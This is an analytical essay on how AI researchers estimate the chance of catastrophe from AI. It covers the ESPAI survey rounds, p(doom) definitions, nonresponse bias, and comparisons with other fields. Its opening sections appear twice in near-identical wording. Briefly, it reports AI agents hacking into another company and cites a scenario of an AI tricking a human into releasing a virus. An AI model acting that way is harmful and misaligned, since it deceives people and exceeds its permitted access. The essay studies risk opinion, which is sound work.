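# How likely experts think it is that their own field will cause a catastrophe, and how AI researchers compare with other scientists

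## What is claimed about AI researchers, and what would a fair comparison need?

Physicists, biologists and engineers have all had to estimate how likely their own work is to end in disaster. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have done so mostly in surveys, and their estimates are high. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For years, its typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the figure was 10% in the latest round.

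Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought this remarkable when only the 2016 round had been done. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, he noted that half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". He asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would see a 5% chance that the field's ultimate goal would turn out extremely bad for humanity. He didn't answer the question, but he plainly expected there to be hardly any.

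Others have since made the same point using aeroplanes. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a fatal crash. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) used Boeing's head of safety instead of the engineers, and added that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, making a comparison without numbers: "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

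Coxon's claim is about the danger itself, Harari's is about what passengers should do, and Ord's is about what researchers believe. That makes Ord's the easiest to test, at least in principle.

### One claim with surveys behind it, and one without

An own-field estimate is the probability that a member of a field gives for a catastrophe caused by that field's work or products. Ord's remark contains two claims: that AI researchers give high own-field estimates, and that other scientists give low ones.

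Data from four rounds of ESPAI support the first claim, but it has opponents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

The second claim lacks comparable evidence, because no published survey appears to have put the ESPAI question to physicists, chemists, biologists or engineers about their own fields. Researchers have reused the wording, but always to ask about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard where the organisers put a version of the question to their audience. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put it to 241 language models. Surveying other fields would not be very expensive. AI Impacts'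 *FAQ* mentions payments of $50 to each of some 2,000 people, or about $100,000 a round.

Biologists might also answer 5% if they were asked the same question and had to type in a percentage. Instead of a comparable survey, there are only scattered safety reports, engineering assessments, interviews and forecasts, which differ from a survey answer in nearly every way that could change the number.

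### Whose figure it is

A practitioner does the research or builds the technology in question. A risk specialist studies its dangers and may also build it. Everyone else is an outsider. These groups give different risk estimates for the same technology, so we would learn little about either field by comparing AI practitioners with risk specialists in biology.

AI itself shows how large the differences can get. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from 2012 to 2014, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports it, philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields gave around 20% for an existential catastrophe, while technical researchers gave around 7%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, cite a 2022 exercise in which several groups estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100.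 The median was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, gave 0.38%. (Only 15 existential-risk specialists took part, and the uncertainty interval around their median ran from 1.9% to 14%.)

The Harvard audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, far above all of them. This is mostly a warning about selection effects, the distortions that arise when people who attend or respond differ from those who don't, because people who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not a random sample. The study also lists other differences from the survey of researchers it used for comparison: the wording had changed, respondents chose from ranges instead of giving their own numbers, and two years had passed.

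Even Ord's phrase "typical leading researcher" needs careful reading. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published at a set of well-regarded venues, so the phrase refers to the median author at a good conference. A fair counterpart in biology would be the median author in a good biology journal, not a biosecurity expert. Climate science may have no counterpart, because a climatologist who fears a billion deaths from warming is worried about other people's emissions, not about harm caused by climate research.

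### How much harm, and by when

AI researchers often state their view as a "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People define it differently, sometimes within one answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such statements published by If Anyone Builds It, includes two estimates from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for the broader outcome of humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period.

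The ESPAI wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes. Other thresholds are much lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Those probabilities are not directly comparable with ESPAI's, because the catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, an amount that single hurricanes have exceeded.

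At the other end, literal extinction is a very demanding standard. A disaster that killed billions would not meet it if some people survived, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that anyone who argues from collapse to extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors. A virologist's 5% estimate for a laboratory accident that kills a million people therefore cannot be compared directly with an AI researcher's 5% estimate for the end of human control over the future.

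Time matters just as much. The general ESPAI question has no end date, though AI Impacts gave about a quarter of the 2023 respondents a version that ends after 100 years. (The median was 5% either way. Either respondents expect any disaster to come within the century, or they paid little attention to the limit.) Engineers usually quote a chance per year, per flight or per reactor, and such figures need converting. If the chance of disaster in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is whatever remains:

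1 − (1 − p)^n

If the risk is 0.1% every year, the risk over 100 years is about 9.5%. An engineer who says "one in a thousand a year" and an AI researcher who says "10% this century" have therefore given almost the same estimate, though the engineer's sounds a hundred times lower.

The formula assumes that p stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a new technology. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, agreed in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. If that chance stayed the same every decade, it would add up to about 65% over a century. Hinton did not give that figure, and his statement does not imply it, because the danger may be concentrated in the years when people are still learning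 to handle the technology.

### By what route, and assuming what

"Future AI advances causing human extinction" covers accidents, deliberate misuse, and harm from systems that work exactly as their makers intended, no matter when it happens or who uses them. A safety report on a particle collider covers only one machine, used as designed. An equivalent of the ESPAI question would ask physicists how likely it is that advances in physics, including nuclear weapons, will cause human extinction or something similar. It would ask biologists the same about advances in biology, including biological weapons. It is much less obvious that the answers to these questions would be low, and I suspect much of the intuitive force of Ord's question comes from readers picturing the collider.

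## What is claimed about AI researchers, and what would a fair comparison need?

Physicists, biologists and engineers have all at times had to estimate how likely their own work is to cause a disaster. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have done so mostly in surveys, and their estimates are high. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The typical respondent long put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. In the latest round the figure was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

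Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thought this remarkable when only the 2016 round had been done. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, he noted that half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-term effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". He asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad for humanity. He didn't answer the question, but he plainly expected there to be very few.

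Others have since made the same point with aeroplanes. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a fatal crash. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used Boeing's head of safety instead of the engineers, and added that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, made the comparison without numbers, writing that "No other human activity poses this level of danger" (quoted in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*).

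Coxon's claim is about the danger itself, Harari's is about what passengers should do, and Ord's is about what researchers believe. That makes Ord's the easiest to test, at least in principle.

### One claim with surveys behind it, and one without

In his remark, Ord claims both that AI researchers give high probabilities for a catastrophe caused by their own field and that other scientists give low ones for theirs. Here, an "own-field estimate" means the probability that a member of a field gives for a catastrophe caused by that field's work or products.

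Four rounds of ESPAI support the first claim, but it also has opponents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

The second claim lacks comparable evidence. No published survey appears to have asked physicists, biologists or engineers the ESPAI question about their own fields. Two studies have reused the wording, but both asked about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a version of the question, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models. Surveying other fields would not be very expensive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's leader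 mentions sending $50 to each of some 2,000 people, or about $100,000 a round.

So biologists might also write 5% if they were given the same question and asked to type a percentage. Instead of such a survey, there are scattered safety reports, engineering assessments, interviews and forecasts, which differ from a survey answer in nearly every way that could change the number.

### Whose figure it is

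A practitioner does the research or builds the technology. A risk specialist studies its dangers, and may or may not build it. Everyone else is an outsider. These groups give different risk estimates for the same technology, so comparing AI practitioners with biology risk specialists would reveal little about either field.

AI itself shows how large the differences can get. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from 2012 to 2014, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports it, philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields gave around 20% for an existential catastrophe, while technical researchers gave around 7%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, cite a 2022 exercise in which several groups estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 4.75% among specialists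 in existential risk, 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, gave 0.38%. (Only 15 existential-risk specialists took part, and the uncertainty interval around their median ran from 1.9% to 14%.)

The Harvard audience was far above all of them, with a median answer in the 40–60% range. This is probably in large part a selection effect, since people who choose to hear about AI and extinction are not a random sample. The organisers also point to changes in the wording, their use of answer ranges instead of letting people give any number, and the two years between their survey and the survey of researchers they compared it with.

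Even Ord's "typical leading researcher" needs some care. AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at a set of well-regarded venues, so the phrase describes the median author at a good conference. A fair counterpart in biology would be the median author in a good biology journal, not a biosecurity expert. Climate science may have no counterpart, because a climatologist who fears a billion deaths from warming is worried about other people's emissions, not about harm caused by climate research.

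### How much harm, and by when

AI researchers often give their view as a "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People define the term differently, and the definition can change the number substantially. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such statements, includes two from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same period.

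The ESPAI wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear how respondents divided their probability between the two outcomes. Other studies use much lower thresholds, so their results can sound grimmer than ESPAI's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an outcome counts as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, an amount that single hurricanes have exceeded. Under that definition, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

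Literal extinction is a very strict definition of catastrophe. A disaster that killed billions would not meet it if some people survived, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who reasons from collapse to extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors. If a virologist gives a 5% chance of a laboratory accident that kills a million people, and an AI researcher gives a 5% chance of humans losing control over the future, the two figures are not directly comparable because they refer to very different outcomes.

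Time matters just as much. The general ESPAI question has no end date, though AI Impacts gave about a quarter of the 2023 respondents a version that ends after 100 years. (The median was 5% either way. Either respondents expect any disaster to come within the century, or they paid little attention to the limit.) Engineers often quote a chance per year, per flight or per reactor, and such figures need converting. If the chance of disaster in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is whatever remains:

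1 − (1 − p)^n

A 0.1% risk each year comes to about 9.5% over 100 years. An engineer who says "one in a thousand a year" and an AI researcher who says "10% this century" have therefore given almost the same estimate, though the engineer's figure is a hundred times smaller because it covers a single year.

The formula only works if p stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a new technology. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, agreed in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If that chance stayed the same for ten decades, the total risk would be 65%. Hinton did not say that, and the 10% figure doesn't imply it, because the danger may be concentrated in the years when people are still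 learning to handle the technology.

### By what route, and assuming what

The ESPAI question about "future AI advances causing human extinction" covers accidents, deliberate misuse, and harm from systems that work exactly as their makers intended, at any time and in anyone's hands, whereas a safety report on a particle collider covers one machine in normal operation. A comparable survey would ask physicists how likely it is that advances in physics, including nuclear weapons, will cause human extinction or something similar, and ask biologists the same about advances in biology, including biological weapons. It is much less obvious that the answers to those questions would be low. Ord's question may be forceful in good part because readers picture the collider.

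Survey respondents don't always give a lower probability to a narrower route to catastrophe, even though one route can't be more likely than all routes combined. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents the general question and others a version about human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. Different people answered the two versions (149 and 162 respectively, by Grace and colleagues' count), so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but a twofold difference between medians can evidently come from wording or chance. Harari and colleagues' "half the engineers" also seems to come from the 10% median. They wrote of over 700 researchers, but that was the size of the whole survey, and only 162 people answered the narrower question.

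A fair comparison also needs to specify whether respondents should assume that their field succeeds. Respondents to the question Ord quoted were told to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of that ever happening, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. If nothing short of full success is dangerous, she should answer 10% to that question but 5% to one without the assumption. Several AI companies have declared general human-level AI as their aim, so "the field's ultimate goal" has a fairly clear meaning in AI, but it is hard to say what the ultimate goal of biology would be.

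Estimates also depend on how experts assume the rest of the world will behave. When the 272 experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt pragmatic mitigations, they put five risks above 10%, down from 18. The compilers at If Anyone Builds It dislike single p(doom) figures because two people may both give a high number, one because they think catastrophe can't be prevented and the other because they think people could prevent it but won't.

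### Where the number comes from

A calculated estimate is a probability that someone derives from a physical or engineering model, while a judged estimate is one that a person gives when asked, without deriving it from a model. The ESPAI figures are judged estimates. So is the 10% that Hinton endorsed in an interview, where he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Axios suggests that people inside an AI laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

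The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) criticised the aeroplane comparison, arguing that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a mass of data, whereas the AI figures are "just made-up numbers". AI Impacts partly agrees. It calls the forecasts rough estimates and would prefer trustworthy models if there were any, but it argues that policy relies on guesses about the future anyway, and that the answers at least disprove the idea that nobody in AI is worried.

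Giansiracusa is right about where the numbers come from, and 10% is not a measured crash rate. It's less clear that this is reassuring about AI. Aircraft engineers can calculate a small risk because they have data from a great many flights, and a field that can't do that calculation can't claim that its risk is small. His objection is a serious problem for comparisons between fields. If a physicist calculates a risk of one in many millions and an AI researcher judges it to be one in twenty, the numbers might differ because the dangers differ, or because only the physicist had a model.

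The form of the answer can also affect the estimate. In one experiment that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for extinction probabilities in the form "1 in X". The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, hardly to 5%. That seems fair, but ESPAI respondents write percentages, while safety reports tend to give odds of one in so many million, and nobody knows how much of the gap this difference explains.

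Finally, the comparison depends on which average is used. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 20%, mostly because of the one 80% answer. If that researcher said 20% instead, the mean would drop to 8% and the median would stay the same. Real answers about AI are skewed in the same way, and Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% beside the latest median of 10%. Ord's "typical" researcher corresponds to the median. Neither average is a share of people. Astral Codex Ten made this mistake when it wrote that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome, when half of them had given such an outcome a chance of at least 5%. A safety committee usually publishes one agreed figure, so a reader can't tell whether one of its members would have said 80%.

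## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe from AI is?

The latest median of 10% comes from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Much has happened since researchers gave those answers. For example, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. No large survey appears to have measured whether such events have made researchers more worried.

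ESPAI is the longest-running survey of its kind. Most arguments about what the field believes are really arguments about how far to trust it.

### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, which nearly quadrupled the number of respondents. This change probably had little effect on the results, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full group.

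| Survey round | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome in question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | "extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained once AI Impacts had removed people it had invited by mistake. (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.)

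The survey contains two kinds of question about disaster. In the first, which Ord quoted, respondents assume that machines will one day outdo human workers at every task (AI Impacts calls this "high-level machine intelligence"). They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers in 2016, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. (They don't add up to 100% because the median for each outcome was calculated separately.) By 2022 the median for "extremely good" had fallen to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%.

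AI Impacts added the second kind of question to its survey in 2022 and puts it near the end. Each respondent gets one version at random. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general version, 10% for the one about loss of control and 5% for the one with a limit of 100 years, which was added that year.

### Has the estimate really doubled?

The median's rise from 5% to 10% is mostly a product of round numbers. People who estimate a probability like this tend to write 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and seldom 7%, so a small change in opinion can make the median jump from one of these numbers to the next.

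In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question put the chance at 10% or more. That was just under half, so the median was below 10%, at 5%. Based on Grace and colleagues' figures, the share was also about 47% across all three versions of the question, weighted by the number of people who answered each. In 2024 the corresponding share was 51%. That rise of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median to 10%. The mean for the general question rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

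The same arithmetic explains most of the odd result that researchers give a higher median for loss of control than for all AI causes combined. In 2023, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control question, and 47% did on the general one. Because only the first share is above half, the median was at least 10% for loss of control and below 10% for all causes, even though the shares were close.

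With samples of about 2,600 and 1,500 answers, chance alone would rarely produce even the smaller shift between 2023 and 2024. But a smaller fraction of those invited took part in 2024, so the mix of respondents may have changed. Concern also did not rise steadily across the surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

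### Worried optimists

Researchers' estimates vary too widely for either 5% or 10% to be a consensus. Portfolio reports that across the three versions in 2024, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, while almost half gave less than 10%. Language models' answers vary much less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and at least a quarter of the human respondents gave answers above that range.

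Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much disagreement, many respondents must be badly wrong. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can sometimes be fairly accurate. That only works if some guesses are too high and others too low, and researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could easily share a mistake.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. A typical respondent might expect AI to be a great benefit and still see some chance of disaster.

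Respondents also disagree about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" was 9%, up from 5% a year earlier. Respondents agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more than it does.

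### The people who didn't reply

A common objection is that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responds to this in AI Impacts' FAQ, and some of her arguments are strong.

The invitation doesn't mention risk, and in 2023 it described the subject as "the future of AI progress". That year, 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried respondents. The true median would then be at about the 47th percentile of the answers that AI Impacts received, where the answer was still 5%. If the least worried 5% of the remainder had also skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile, where the answer was again 5%. The claim that unconcerned researchers distort the result by quitting in disgust is therefore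 wrong.

The people who never began the survey are a bigger problem. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. Such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists, as AI Impacts points out, but the sample could still be biased. AI Impacts' better evidence is that only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists can't make up much of the sample. Among respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little or very little, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

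That last result shows that the median isn't due to people who worry a lot about AI. But it also shows that people who say they can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same typical answer as everyone else. Their 5% can't rest on much analysis, and may only mean that they think a catastrophe is unlikely but don't really know.

The other checks are mixed:

- Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of the people contacted, so this can't shift the results much.
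- Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. A perfectly representative sample would include more of them, which would push the estimate up.
- In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of organisations known for work on AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response. She says herself that this wasn't a careful experiment.
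- In 2024 she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

None of this rules out a moderate bias, which would be enough to change the headline result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Since only 15% of the people contacted replied, those respondents made up about 9% of the whole group. For a majority of the whole group to hold that view, about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have to share it. If only 45% of them did, 13 percentage points fewer than among respondents, the field's median would be below 5%. An even smaller bias could change the 10% median from 2024, because only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

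The survey could be much further off and still support AI Impacts' most modest conclusion, that it's false to say nobody who works in AI is worried. If only a quarter of the researchers who didn't respond would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, about 30% of the field would still put it that high.

Some critics suspect that the survey's funders, named by Grace and colleagues as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wanted alarming numbers. Grace answers that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to pay respondents to reduce bias and then introduce it on purpose. Her team also registered its analysis plan in advance in 2023 and published the anonymised data. Sceptics can therefore repeat the calculations, but they can't learn the opinions of the people who didn't respond.

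### Does the wording put the idea into people's heads?

Respondents who see a box labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may feel they should give it a probability above zero. AI Impacts replies that half of the 2023 respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. It also tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer. These are sensible precautions against overemphasizing extinction, but respondents still see the box.

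The answers themselves are better evidence that wording matters. Everyone in 2023 received the five-outcome question, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. A random half then received the general extinction question, where the mean was 16.2%. The second number should usually be lower, because the first question covers every kind of extremely bad outcome and tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence arrives, while the second covers only extinction and similar disempowerment and makes no such assumption. The answers are consistent only if respondents see a lot of danger in AI that never reaches high-level machine intelligence, and it seems unlikely that most of them had this in mind. Perhaps having to make five numbers add up to 100% forces people to leave room for the good outcomes. The change of format nearly doubled the mean, though the median was 5% both times.

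Researchers' answers about dates are even more inconsistent. In 2024, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance for the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, by 2098. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in every earlier round and can't explain it. They list this sensitivity to wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and AI Impacts lists inconsistent predictions first among the survey's weaknesses.

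So this objection is partly right. A median of 10% isn't meaningfully different from one of 5%, or perhaps 3%. But every version of the question in every ESPAI round has produced a median of 5% or 10%, and no critic has shown that a neutral wording would bring it close to zero.

### A probability without a story

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to extinction forecasts in general. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious ones. According to the article, the forecasts give very few details about how software would kill more than eight billion people.

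When pressed, people who fear extinction describe specific ways it could happen. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a very capable system could trick a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks this greatly underestimates the laboratory work. He says the whole process fails if one piece of the sequence, the temperature or the ordering is wrong.

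ESPAI can't settle that dispute, because AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents how the catastrophe would happen. It does ask about some of the steps that arguments for extinction rely on, and respondents were lukewarm about them. In 2023, they judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was "take actions to attain power", which is central to a well-known argument for extinction-level danger. The median answer was "even chance" when respondents were asked whether AI that does nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years.

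These answers are compatible with a 5% or 10% risk. If one step towards a disaster has a 30% chance of happening, the disaster itself can still have a 5% chance. Disempowerment could also happen without a power-seeking machine. But the answers suggest that most respondents aren't working from one detailed scenario that they find convincing. In written comments, some mentioned catastrophes other than extinction, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total risk.

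Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is harder to satisfy. Humanity's survival over the next fifty years wouldn't refute a 10% estimate, which implies a 90% chance of survival. Her objection applies to treating the number as a scientific finding, but not to using the survey as a record of opinion.

### What other surveys found

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey with nearly the same design as AI Impacts' ESPAI surveys, putting the five-outcome question to much the same population. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part, a higher response rate than in any of the last three ESPAI rounds. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, whereas the median in AI Impacts' own surveys has never been below 5%.

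A 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the branch of AI that deals with language, asked whether they agreed with a statement instead of asking for a probability. The statement was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed, which people have cited as proof of alarm, and 64% disagreed. These results are difficult to compare with ESPAI because one person might call a 5% risk plausible and another might not. The participants were also only about 5% of the 6,323 people in the target population.

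Most experts give optimistic answers when surveys ask broadly how they feel about the future of AI. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 2% were extremely pessimistic. Most ESPAI respondents were also optimistic.

In the most recent poll, a small one from October 2026, the trade publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% of them expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect on humanity, and 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good one. The 9.7% doesn't confirm ESPAI's 10%, because it is a share of people and not a probability. The same people seemed more worried about AI that improves itself, and 30.4% found it very plausible that such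 a system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

Specialists in AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, the median was 25% among 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI-safety communities who let the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security publish their survey answers. A higher figure is to be expected from people who have built careers around the problem. It may reflect how closely they have studied the question, or people who already think the risk is high may be more likely to study it.

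In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. The arguments may persuade people who take the time to learn them. But people who are already uneasy are also more likely to read about AI safety, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

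*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can reconsider after seeing how the group responded. ESPAI respondents don't get that opportunity. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. An expert could put all five above 10% and still think extinction very unlikely.

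Researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI systems are hard to find in any of these surveys. The ESPAI team thinks they are probably under-represented in its 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws names. This probably makes the estimate too low. Portfolio cites a separate panel study in which the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Some employees also give very high figures in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. But staff who speak to the press are not a random sample. Adding their quieter colleagues would change the median for the whole field only a little if they are a small part of it. It would matter much more to anyone who wants to know what the builders of the most capable systems think, which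 can't be learned from ESPAI.

### Why only 3% name it as their main concern

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London reported on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In answer to one question, respondents described their main concern in their own words, and only about 3% named existential risk.

The 3% needn't be wrong even if ESPAI's result is right, because the two surveys asked for different things. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, clearly prefers its own methods. It notes that the other team had a response rate of 4%, wasn't transparent about how it chose its population and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but ESPAI did have a higher response rate.

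A question about researchers' main concern records only the concern they rank first. A researcher might give a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment at some unspecified time and a 95% chance that AI-generated falsehoods will damage elections within five years, and then name misinformation as her main concern. If every researcher gave these answers, the ESPAI median would be 10%, but 0% of respondents to the other survey would name existential risk. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind first, while ESPAI respondents read a description of the outcome and estimate its probability.

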